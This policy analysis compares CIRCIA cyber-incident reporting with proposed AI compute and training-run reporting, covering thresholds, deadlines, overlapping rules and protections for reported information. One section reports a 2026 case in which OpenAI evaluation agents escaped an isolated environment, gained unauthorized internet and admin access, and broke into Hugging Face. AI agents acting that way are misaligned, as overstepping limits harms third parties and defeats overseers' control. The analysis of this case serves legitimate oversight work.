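A compute threshold avoids questions about sectors, industry codes and customers. For most current language models, the number of operations in the main round of training is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

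A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would require

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Its developer would have to report under a threshold of 10^26.

The rule would still need some definitions. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. The formula also leaves out the later training stages that refine a model, which BIS would have counted. A developer close to the threshold could avoid reporting by training on slightly less data. In the first example, cutting the data by just over one-sixth would be enough.

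Few companies would have to report. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 dates from 2024, and the number has probably grown. At the lower of Epoch AI's growth rates, fourfold a year, training compute would have increased about 20-fold between September 2024 and November 2026. A developer whose largest run then used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and which increased its compute at that rate, would now be at the threshold. Many developers do not publish the compute they use, so a precise current count is difficult. Even if 50 companies had to report, CISA's proposal would cover more than 6,000 times as many organizations.

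An AI rule that covered so few companies would avoid most of the dispute over CIRCIA's scope. Restaurant chains and rural water utilities would not have to work out whether it applied to them, and the agency could call every company near the threshold. The SBA's size limits, the sector plans and the worry about burdening small businesses would hardly matter. Companies would argue about whether the threshold still identified the right models and whose computing power should be added together.

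### What would replace the dispute over scope

Growth in computing power would bring more developers over a fixed threshold, but gains in efficiency would take some back below it by letting them build equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year. A model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would take 1.5 × 10^25 three years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The threshold could therefore cover too many companies and still miss models as capable as those that had worried Congress. Raising it would solve the first problem but worsen the second. An agency could add a test of what models can do, but would then lose much of the simplicity that makes a compute threshold attractive.

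Developers could also split a training run between companies. One company might train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and pass it to another, which continues with 5 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company would have crossed the threshold alone. CISA's practice of covering the whole organization would not help if the companies were separate. A rule could require the second company to count the computing power already spent on the model. That would work only if the first company disclosed the figure, which it might not do for a model that anyone can download.

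Cloud operators would have trouble reporting their customers' training runs, because they usually cannot see what a customer is computing. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of their maximum. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. The operator knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it can calculate that the customer performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. It cannot tell from this whether the customer trained one large model, trained many small ones or ran a finished model for its users.

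If the customer split the same work evenly among four operators, each would supply at most 6.25 × 10^25 operations, and none would have reason to report a run above the threshold. Training across several providers is slower and harder to organize, which limits such evasion but does not rule it out. A rule would therefore be easier to follow if operators reported only the hardware they own and who rents large amounts of it, while developers reported what they train. The agency could then compare the two sets of reports and question any customer who had rented enough computing power for a large run but had not reported one.

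## What triggers a report, when it is due and what it contains

Under the 2024 proposal, a covered entity would have to report a cyber incident only if it leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes a computer system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority."

### The four impact tests

CISA based its tests closely on the minimum that Congress had set. An incident is reportable if it causes any of the following:

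- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone can read the company's information, alter it or stop the company from using it;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of the company's operations;
- a disruption of the company's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access to the company's systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud company, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

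To decide whether a loss is "substantial," CISA would consider its type, volume, impact and duration rather than apply a numerical threshold. A public website going down for a few minutes would not normally count, but it might for a webmail provider, because the website is the service it sells. An intruder who stays in a network for a long time would usually cause a substantial loss, and one who briefly obtains an administrator's credentials could too.

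The safety test would cover an attack that makes a chemical release noticeably more likely, or one that blocks 911 calls. The disruption test would cover a small rural hospital that cannot operate because ransomware hit the company that keeps its medical records. The hospital would have to report, but the records company would have to do so only if it was a covered entity and suffered enough harm itself.

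The supply-chain test has no minimum level of harm. If a tampered software update lets an intruder into a company's business systems, the company must report even if it has no sign that data was taken. CISA thinks Congress left out a minimum on purpose. Attacks such as the one on SolarWinds can do little damage to each victim and still harm the country as a whole. CISA can see how far such an attack has spread only if all the victims report.

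Under every test, the harm must already have happened. A federal council on incident reporting had recommended a model definition that included incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" harm. CISA left that part out because the statute requires an actual impact. Companies would therefore not have to report a blocked phishing email, a failed login attempt, or malware that antivirus software had quarantined.

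Some commenters also asked CISA to limit reporting to critical systems, but it declined. Congress had told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attack was, but CISA decided that this should not affect whether an incident had to be reported. Other companies also need to be warned about old, simple methods that still work.

The proposal excludes lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and threats of disruption that an extortionist never carries out. It also excludes an incident that someone causes in good faith after a specific request from the system's owner or operator. An example is an accidental outage during a penetration test, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. This exclusion matters to AI developers because they have their models attack computer systems to measure what the models can do.

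### When the clocks start

The company has 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred, which may be long after the attack began. It must report even if it does not know the cause, as long as it has suffered one of the four harms and reasonably believes that someone may have caused it without lawful authority. CISA argued that it could not warn other companies in time if victims waited to confirm the cause.

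A company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attacker only threatened a disruption. A company that ignores such a threat has nothing to report. If a negotiator pays on the company's behalf, the company must still report, and the negotiator must tell it so. If the company pays within the 72-hour period for reporting an incident, it may cover the incident and the payment in one report due at the end of that period, which can give it up to two more days to report the payment.

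A company must "promptly" send a supplemental report when it obtains required information that it lacked at first. If it pays a ransom after its first report, it has 24 hours to send a supplemental one. CISA made the notice that closes an incident optional, but a company that never sends that notice must still send updates.

### What a report contains

The company would have to identify itself and describe the affected systems and their locations, when the incident began and when the company detected it, and the effect on its operations. It would list the categories of information the intruder may have obtained, the weaknesses the intruder used and the defenses in place. CISA also wants technical traces of the attack, a copy of any malicious software the company has, and whatever the company knows about who was responsible. The company would also have to say how it is responding and whether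 it has brought in law enforcement or outside help. After a ransom payment, it would add the amount, the payment instructions and whether the attacker did what it had promised in return. CISA could ask for more through its online form.

The company must also keep the underlying evidence, such as system logs, messages from the attacker, copies of affected machines and investigators' reports. It must preserve these records from the time it forms its reasonable belief or pays a ransom, whichever comes first, until at least two years after its latest required report. If a company sends its last supplemental report 18 months after the first, it must keep the records for about three and a half years. It does not have to create records it does not already have.

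### Too many reports, and too much detail

Swalwell's warning about "worthless data" and the power company's estimate that it would file 600 reports a month both concern the breadth of these tests. CISA answers that the statutory minimum is high enough to exclude routine and minor incidents, and it gives examples of events that companies don't have to report.

Six hundred reports a month is about 20 a day, which is hard to reconcile with CISA's examples. The company may have counted many events that CISA would not want reported. If so, the proposal's wording is part of the reason, because the disruption test contains no word such as "substantial" or "serious." CISA says in its explanation that it reads some level of significance into the test, but a cautious lawyer would look first at the rule's text. A law firm note, Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure"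 Entities*, describes the proposal as covering any cyber incident that disrupts business. CISA adds to the pressure to report by encouraging companies that are unsure either to report or to call the agency.

CISA could fix much of this by adding "substantial" to the disruption test, since the statute lets it raise the threshold for a reportable incident. The number of reports under the supply-chain test is harder to reduce without losing information. If one tampered update reached 10,000 covered entities, CISA could receive 10,000 reports. After the first few hundred, most would add little beyond another victim to the count. A shorter form for later victims would preserve the count and save them work.

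The other objection is that a company may not be able to find out enough in 72 hours. Morrison Foerster points to the detailed requirements for reports and records. Three days into an attack, the people who know the answers are often still trying to restore the systems, and early findings can be wrong. Commenters on CISA's 2022 request for information had already asked the agency to remember that reporting companies would be victims.

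CISA would require only information that is available and applicable, and companies would fill the gaps in supplemental reports. This answers the complaint that the rule requires information companies cannot provide. It does less to reduce the workload, because someone must still go through a long list of questions and decide which ones the company can answer. CISA could reduce that work by asking for a few facts within 72 hours, such as the affected systems, the method of entry and any technical traces, and setting a later date for the rest. It would still receive the information it needs to warn other companies.

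### How a training-run report differs

A company files an incident report after an attack has harmed it. Training a large model, by contrast, is lawful, and the developer decides when it starts. The table compares CISA's proposal with the 2024 BIS proposal.

| | Incident report | Training-run report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to the reporting company | A training run above 10^26 FLOP, planned or under way |
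| Timing | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Every quarter, covering the next six months |
| Contents | The attack, the damage and the response | Plans, then security measures, control of the model weights and test results |
| Who holds the facts | The victim, the attacker and sometimes a service provider | The developer, and in part its cloud or data-center operator |
| Signs of a missing or false report | Outages, leaked data, reports from other victims | Mismatches with records of hardware, rentals and computing work |

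A developer can answer most of the BIS questions more easily than a victim can answer CISA's, because it chose the hardware and the data and is not under attack when it reports. Errors are also likely to have different causes, since a victim may honestly misjudge what happened, while a developer may change its plans or choose a favorable way of counting its computing power.

Outsiders often notice a serious cyber incident, for example when customers cannot log in, an extortionist publishes stolen files, or another victim finds the same intruder. CISA's proposal relies on this by letting the agency question a company after reading public reports or other information the government holds. Attacks can still escape notice, especially if the intruder only copies data.

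A training run gives outsiders much less to notice. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 25,000 chips would draw 35 megawatts. The local utility would know about such a customer but could not tell from the electricity bill whether the chips were training one model or answering users' questions.

Rental records help, but a developer could still understate the size of a run. In the earlier example, 25,000 rented chips running at 40 percent of their maximum reached 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. If the developer claimed only 32 percent, the reported total would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. The rental records could not disprove that claim, so the agency would need the developer's own records of the run or measurements taken on the machines.

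### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also took full control of one server and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system.

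Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators linked the models to the attack the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

CIRCIA's reporting duty was not in force, so we can only infer from the 2024 proposal whether either company would have had to report.

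Hugging Face would probably have had to report if it was a covered entity. The theft of private data and the control of its servers look like a substantial loss of confidentiality, and an incident has to meet only one of the rule's tests. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The duty to report would still apply, because the definition of a cyber incident depends on lawful authority, not motive.

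The exclusion for good-faith testing would probably not apply either. CISA would extend it to harm that spreads to a service provider's customers when the provider authorizes a test of its own systems. OpenAI authorized an evaluation, but the agents entered servers belonging to Hugging Face, which had not asked for a test.

If Hugging Face formed a reasonable belief by the time of its announcement on 16 July, its report was due by 19 July. That was a day before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI, so the first report could not have named the company responsible. Hugging Face would have had to add the name in a supplemental report.

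OpenAI would probably not have had to report the damage its own models caused to Hugging Face, because the proposal puts the duty on the covered entity that suffers the harm. CISA says, for example, that a cloud provider need not report harm to a customer merely because the attacker came through the provider's service.

The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems, which might also have required a report. They obtained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June and caused an outage there on 4 July. By 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customer data and products were unaffected, so the disruption test might not apply. The administrator access is closer to CISA's examples of a substantial loss of confidentiality.

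OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to attack software, and that an evaluation gone wrong resembles a penetration test gone wrong. But CISA's example of a contractor's mistake assumes that the contractor was working within the terms of the contract. OpenAI had told the models to attack specific test software, had not given them internet access, and later described their actions as ones "that no human directed." CISA also accepts that an incident can be reportable when an employee gains administrator access without authorization. An AI agent that does the same seems comparable, although the proposal does not mention such agents. OpenAI would probably have had to report the compromise of its own systems, but it would have had a serious argument for not reporting it.

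The deadline depends on when OpenAI first had a reasonable belief that a covered incident had occurred. If it had that belief when it opened an internal security incident on 5 July, its report was due on 8 July, three days before the agents began running programs on Hugging Face's servers. If it formed that belief only after the alarm on 19 July, the report was due on 22 July, a day after its public disclosure.

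Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how serious this was. The earlier deadline would be easier to defend if the team's knowledge counted as the company's. Even a report on 8 July would have described trouble inside OpenAI without indicating that Hugging Face was the next target.

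### What a training-run report would have revealed

The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Its training included runs that began in May and June. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, so its training may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If it did, and if the BIS rule had been in force, OpenAI's notice of 15 April 2026 would have had to include any of that training the company had already planned.

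The government would then have known about the model roughly three months before the attack. The current voluntary framework for government access before release could easily have missed the model, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, officials would also have had a short list of developers to call and might have identified OpenAI a little sooner.

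The report would probably not have warned them that an attack was coming. If BIS had sent its detailed questions on 15 April, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 15 May, before the agents first gained unauthorized internet access on 26 May. OpenAI could have honestly described its test environment as isolated, without knowing that the isolation would fail. Its next quarterly notice would have been due on 15 July, after the break-in but four days before the alarm at OpenAI, so that notice could also have honestly left out the attack.

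BIS planned to ask about security and test results, so it could have asked whether OpenAI tested models with fewer safeguards and what would happen if those models reached the internet. A good answer might have revealed a weakness, but officials would have needed to recognize it from a written description and persuade OpenAI to fix it within a few weeks.

### What an AI rule could take from CIRCIA

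An AI rule could use fixed deadlines, but the main report should be due before training starts. A cluster of 500,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than six days. If the developer had 72 hours after starting to report, the run could be half finished before the agency learned of it. A 72-hour deadline would suit later changes, such as a decision to enlarge a run so that it will cross the threshold. As with CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" standard, the clock could start when the developer reasonably expects the run to cross it.

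Supplemental reports would carry over to AI with little change. A developer could report its plans early and correct them if it added chips, moved the work to another site or trained for longer than expected. The rule would need to say when the duty to update ends, because developers often continue to refine a model after its main training run. It would be practical to end the duty when the declared run ends and to require a new notice for any later training that adds a stated amount of computing power.

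A duty to keep records for two years after the last report would be even more useful for training runs than for cyber incidents, because the agency could use the records to check a developer's claim about how heavily it used its chips. CISA's proposal requires companies to keep only the records they already have, which is reasonable for victims of an unexpected attack. An AI developer can prepare before a training run, so an AI rule should require it to log the chips it used, the hours they ran and the operations they performed.

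The four impact tests would not work as a trigger for training-run reports, because a run can succeed without harming anyone. The agency also could not use CISA's list of questions, most of which are about an attacker, or expect customers and other victims to reveal that a report was missing.

Developers would need a separate duty to report failures of control, such as a model leaving its test environment. Some AI bills already set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. To be useful in a case like OpenAI's, the deadline would have to run from the first unauthorized internet access that staff notice, even if no one has been harmed yet.

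## Overlap with other reporting rules, and the cost of reporting

A publicly traded defense contractor that suffers a serious cyberattack must already file several reports. It must notify the Pentagon within 72 hours and disclose the attack to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. If the attackers took personal data, state law usually requires notices as well. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that CIRCIA would add a report to CISA without replacing these duties.

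Some of this overlap is deliberate. Rules meant to protect national security tend to have short deadlines and require reports to a federal agency, according to CISA, while privacy and consumer rules often require the company to tell the people affected. A confidential report to CISA would not inform investors or patients. The overlap is wasteful when several agencies collect the same facts about the same attack, each on its own form.

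### The Council and its 2023 report

CIRCIA created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council to reduce this duplication. The Secretary of Homeland Security chairs it, and more than 30 agencies began meeting in June 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). DHS sent the Council's findings to Congress on 19 September 2023. The Council had counted 52 federal reporting requirements, of which 45 were in force at 22 agencies and seven were proposed.

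The law firm Wiley summarized the findings in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules just required reporting "promptly." Agencies interpreted terms such as "substantial loss" and "disruption" differently. Some agencies took reports through web portals and others by email. Some communications companies had to send the Federal Communications Commission two reports on the same incident.

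The Council made eight recommendations. Agencies would adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline of 72 hours, common terminology and a standard form. They would also accept later updates, share reports with one another, coordinate their contacts with victims, and let companies delay a public notice that might alert an attacker. The deadline could be shorter for attacks on vital national functions and longer for incidents that only exposed personal data. TechTarget's *DHS Tackles Cyber Incident Reporting Inconsistencies With Report to Congress* (2023) also lists a single web portal.

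The Council could not make any agency follow this advice. DHS therefore suggested that Congress authorize agencies to align their rules with the recommendations even where other laws prevented it. Wiley thought the advice might have come too late for the SEC, which had just created a public disclosure duty at odds with most other reporting rules. CISA also could not adopt the whole model definition, because CIRCIA requires actual harm.

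### How the exception works

CIRCIA gives companies one way to avoid reporting twice. A company does not have to report to CISA if it reports to another federal agency under conditions CISA set out in the 2024 proposal.

1. A law, regulation or contract must require the other report. A voluntary report does not count.
2. The report must contain substantially similar information. CISA would accept a different format if the contents were "functionally equivalent," meaning that they allowed the same analysis. It declined to define the standard further and kept the decision for itself.
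3. CISA must receive the report by the time the company would have had to file with CISA directly.
4. CISA and the other agency must have signed an information-sharing agreement. CISA would list these agreements on a public website, and each company would have to check that one covered both it and the report in question.
5. The agencies must have a working way to transfer reports in time.

Under the third condition, the time another agency gives companies to report and the time it takes to forward the report to CISA can total no more than 72 hours. An agency that gives companies 36 hours has another 36 to forward each report, while one that gives them 72 must forward it instantly. CIRCIA separately requires federal agencies to send CISA any incident report within 24 hours, so an agency that used all of that time could give companies no more than 48.

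How soon a report is due also depends on what starts the clock. A rule that gives a company 24 hours after it confirms an attack may be slower than CISA's, because confirmation can come days or weeks after the company first reasonably believes an attack has occurred.

The Council's model deadline of 72 hours makes this condition hard to meet. If every agency adopted that deadline, each would need an instant link to CISA before its reports could qualify. The Pentagon's 72-hour rule has the same problem. Rules that allow 60 days would fail the condition no matter how similar their contents were.

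Covington notes that CISA identified no existing requirement that would satisfy the exception, although CISA promised to work in good faith to complete agreements before the rule took effect. An agreement with the Pentagon would probably help the most companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the proposal would cover 72,000 defense contractors that already report to the Pentagon, the largest group under the sector criteria. They make up about 23 percent of CISA's estimate of all covered entities, and an agreement could spare them a second report on any attack that both rules cover.

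### What industry asked for

In 2022 many commenters asked for a single national contact point, run by DHS or CISA. BSA, a software trade group, proposed that a report to another federal agency be presumed similar enough unless CISA rebutted that presumption. Others suggested that existing rules for credit unions, nuclear reactors, pipelines and health data were similar enough.

After the proposal came out, NAFCU, a credit union association, objected in *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* that CISA wanted more detailed forensic information and follow-up reports than the credit unions' own regulator. It warned that this difference could make the exception harder to use. Each question CISA adds makes another agency's report less likely to count as equivalent, so a shorter form would let more companies use the exception as well as save them work.

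Companies raised the issue again at the June 2026 town halls, asking CISA to align its rule with SEC disclosures, health privacy law and state requirements. CISA promised to coordinate with other regulators but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. Covington infers that harmonization could be limited.

Officials may still have worked to fit the rule to existing requirements, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross claimed, according to Federal News Network. CISA could borrow other agencies' definitions while requiring a second report from everyone. Once the rule is public, a better test of his claim will be how many agreements CISA has signed, and with which agencies.

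### What CISA expected the rule to cost

CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Dividing these amounts by the 210,525 reports it expected gives:

- total cost: $2.6 billion ÷ 210,525 = about $12,350 per report
- industry's share: about $6,650
- the government's share: about $5,700

These averages are a poor guide to what a company would pay to file one report. Industry's largest cost is the time spent learning what the rule requires, followed by keeping records. Reporting comes third. CISA also expected about 13 million organizations to spend some time finding out that the rule did not cover them, or 41 for every covered entity. If each of them used only $30 worth of staff time, they would account for $390 million, more than a quarter of industry's total, without sending a single report.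 (The $30 is an illustration, not CISA's figure.)

Harmonization might therefore reduce the official total only slightly. A company that used the exception would still have to read the rule and check for an agreement. But the official figures probably understate the burden of a duplicate report during an attack, when the people who must write it are also needed to restore the systems.

The number of reports is uncertain too. CISA's main estimate assumed that 5 percent of covered entities would have an incident to report, with 2 and 10 percent as the low and high cases. At 5 percent a year, there would be about 126,000 incidents from 2026 to 2033. The remaining 84,000 or so projected reports would be ransom payment reports, updates and other filings.

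CISA based the range on voluntary reports, two mandatory federal programs and a commercial study of cyber losses. It acknowledged that none of these sources fully represented the companies its rule would cover. Under the Pentagon's rule, 0.725 percent of defense contractors had reported. At that rate, CISA would receive about 18,000 incident reports over the eight years.

Industry's main challenge suggests that CISA's cost estimate may be too low. The power company that expected to file about 65,000 reports through 2033 would account for nearly a third of CISA's projected total. CISA's 5 percent rate implies one reportable incident per company every 20 years. If companies generally read the definition of a reportable incident as broadly as the power company seems to have, the cost estimate would be much too low.

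Even a large error might be tolerable given the scale of cybercrime losses. Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the $2.6 billion with losses estimated at more than $450 billion in 2024. CISA put the annualized cost at $244.6 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about one dollar in every 1,840 of those losses. Nobody has shown that it would, and CISA described the benefits only in words. Part of the losses also comes from fraud against individuals, which reports from infrastructure companies would do little to stop.

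A compute reporting rule would avoid much of CIRCIA's cost, because millions of organizations would not have to study it to learn they were exempt. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies each filed four times a year, each filing would take about 83 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, a filing would cost $12,500, close to CIRCIA's average, but the industry would pay only $750,000 a year.

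### The duties AI developers already face

Frontier developers have fewer reporting duties than a bank or a power company, but they answer to several levels of government. Some states have passed laws that require reports of AI safety incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer knows that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the one BIS proposed. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The federal BIS proposal has stalled, but Commerce could revive it under the Defense Production Act.

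The Pentagon may become another recipient of reports. On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (The Vanguard USA, 2026). It would apply to companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did.

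These contractors would describe how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and would disclose known or suspected security incidents such as espionage or theft. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill is before the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not yet law.

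If S. 5601 became law, CISA's rule took effect as proposed, and a spy stole a contractor's model weights, the contractor would probably have to file one report with the Pentagon and another with CISA, each within 72 hours. The Pentagon report would meet the first condition of CIRCIA's exception because federal law required it. It might fail the second if the Pentagon asked mainly about the insider and CISA wanted technical traces of the intrusion. The two deadlines could start running at different times, since recognizing a national security risk may take longer than recognizing a theft. The exception would also require the Pentagon to have an agreement with CISA and an instant way to forward the report.

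Routine filings could conflict in smaller ways. Under the BIS proposal, companies would have filed on fixed quarterly dates such as 15 April and 15 July, which are 91 days apart. A developer that recertified to the Pentagon on the same dates would miss the 90-day limit by a day or two in three of the four quarters of a non-leap year. The two agencies could easily avoid this, but only if they compared their schedules while drafting the rules.

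### Whether DHS's experience would help

DHS can claim some experience as a coordinator. It has an inventory of federal reporting rules and a model form, and CISA has consulted every federal agency that oversees such a rule. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that DHS met all 13 CIRCIA requirements due by March 2024. Those requirements included submitting the proposed rule, so the finding shows that DHS can complete assigned tasks, but it does not show that companies now file fewer reports.

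No one has benefited from the exception so far, partly because the duty to report has not begun, but also because CISA did not announce a qualifying rule in the more than two years after the 2024 proposal. DHS can try to persuade other agencies to change their deadlines but cannot order them to. Commerce would have had the same difficulty in DHS's role.

DHS's experience would be more useful for AI if the department helped draft the rules before they took effect. DHS knows that an exception can fail because triggers differ or a data link is missing. There are only a few federal AI duties to align, and most are still proposals, so DHS could settle these details in advance instead of asking 22 agencies to revise rules they already enforce. However, its work has mostly concerned federal agencies. The Council defined duplication as reporting the same incident to more than one federal agency,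 and CIRCIA's exception recognizes only reports to federal agencies. Under an AI law that copied the exception, a developer that had already reported to a state or to the European Commission would still have to report to the federal government.

### An exception, a single intake point or preemption

With a single intake point, a company would file one report and the government would pass it to every agency entitled to see it. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues for giving CISA this role, with other agencies free to ask follow-up questions when their work requires. A small version already exists at the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, which has the companies it regulates send their incident reports to CISA.

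This arrangement relieves companies more reliably than an exception, because they do not have to work out whether one report can replace another. It requires the agencies to agree on common questions and a deadline early enough for all of them. Combining the reports also creates a security risk. Town hall participants warned CISA about gathering details of many companies' systems and weaknesses in one place, and a file of every developer's training plans would be an even more attractive target for foreign spies.

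Preemption, in which Congress overrides state law, would remove duties that the other two approaches cannot. But if Congress barred state reporting in January 2027 and the federal rule took as long as CISA's, the reports might not reach any government in the United States until after mid-2031. States might also lose information they need for their own investigations.

A single intake point looks like the best choice for compute and training-run reports, because few existing federal systems would have to change. Congress could name the receiving agency in the statute and require Commerce and the Pentagon to use that agency's form, adding their own questions where necessary. It could preempt state reporting requirements only where they cover the same facts, and only from the day the federal duty takes effect. Developers would still have to notify the European Commission, but the receiving agency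 could accept a copy of that notice for any facts the federal form also requires.

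## Protection of reported information

Sending every report to one agency saves companies work, but it also means that a leak or misuse by that agency could do more harm. A report to CISA can describe a weakness that the company hasn't repaired yet, or a mistake that its customers might sue over. Congress wrote the main protections into CIRCIA, so most of them do not depend on CISA's final rule.

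### Public records, privilege and lawsuits

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The U.S. Code exempts CIRCIA reports from that law and from similar state, tribal and local laws, so the exemption still applies if a copy reaches a state agency. A company can also designate its report as commercial, financial and proprietary information. The exemption doesn't cover information about the attack that is published elsewhere, so a journalist couldn't get a hospital's report from CISA but could still read any notice that the hospital had to send its patients.

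Filing a report does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Without this safeguard, a company that told CISA what its lawyers had found might lose the right to withhold those findings from someone suing it. Trade secret protection could also be lost, because it lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The safeguard preserves only existing rights, so an ordinary email does not become privileged by being included in a report. Reports are also exempt from the rules on private contacts with officials who are making a decision, so a bank could report an attack while CISA was considering a regulation that affected the bank.

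CIRCIA bars lawsuits against a company for submitting a report, as long as the report follows the statute and the rule. This immunity is narrow, since people can still sue the company for losing their data or failing to deliver. Those are the usual grounds for lawsuits after an attack, and suits over reporting it to the government are rare.

The restriction on evidence will probably help companies more. Nobody may demand the report during a lawsuit or use it in a proceeding before a court or regulator. The same applies to drafts, messages and other records the company created solely to prepare the report. Suppose a pipeline company hires investigators after an attack and uses their findings both to restore its systems and to fill in CISA's form. Someone suing the company could still seek the findings and the server logs, because neither was created solely for the report.

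### Who may use a report

Any federal agency may receive, keep and use the information, but only for these purposes:

- cybersecurity;
- identifying a cyber threat or a security vulnerability;
- dealing with a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction;
- dealing with a serious threat to a child;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a crime connected with the reported incident, or one of several other offenses, including espionage and theft of trade secrets.

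A prosecutor could therefore use a report to look for the attacker, but would need other evidence at trial. Tax authorities would normally have no permitted reason to use one.

CISA must review each report immediately for links to a continuing threat and, where it can, send out anonymized technical warnings. It must also hide the victim's identity whenever it gives information from a report to infrastructure companies or the public, but it can include the victim's name when it shares the report within the federal government.

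CIRCIA's section on protections sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report. An older DHS law does penalize officials who leak infrastructure information that companies share voluntarily. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §673* lists the penalties as a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. General criminal law on trade secrets might cover some leaks of CIRCIA reports, but an explicit penalty would be clearer.

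### The bar on regulatory use

Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not regulate a company using information about an incident that they obtained solely through the company's direct report to CISA. If a water utility reports that an intruder got in with a password nobody had changed for years, a state regulator can't fine the utility based solely on that report.

The word "solely" limits this protection. The regulator could still fine the utility if its own inspection found the old password. The statute is less clear on whether the regulator could read the report and then ask the utility for the same facts. The utility would call that a regulatory use of the report, while the regulator would say it had relied only on the answers.

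The bar also does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. Otherwise the regulator could no longer use information that it previously received directly. But this exception makes harmonization riskier for companies. If the credit unions' regulator accepted CISA's form instead of its own, it could take enforcement action against them using the extra forensic detail that CISA wants. Filing two separate reports would be more work for a credit union but would keep that detail out of an enforcement case.

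Agencies may also use reports when they write or carry out general cybersecurity regulations. If 200 companies reported the same weakness, a regulator with the necessary authority could require every company in the industry to fix it.

Information that CISA obtains by subpoena has much weaker protection. When CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks the company for information, and the answer is as well protected as a report. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, its director may give the response to the Attorney General or a federal regulator when the facts might justify a prosecution or enforcement action, and they may use it for either purpose. JD Supra describes the 2024 proposal the same way. A company that has missed its deadline therefore has a strong reason to answer CISA's first request.

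### The lapse of the 2015 information-sharing law

The 2015 information-sharing law offers similar protections to companies that share threat data voluntarily. It also protects them from antitrust claims when they share data with one another. Congress did not renew the law before its ten-year term expired at the end of 30 September 2025. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explained that from 1 October companies could no longer rely on its limits on liability, public disclosure and regulatory use, or on its antitrust protection.

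On 12 November 2025 Congress renewed CISA 2015 until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A spending law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the extension as retroactive to the original expiry. Companies that had shared data during the gaps therefore regained their protection, but could not have counted on it at the time.

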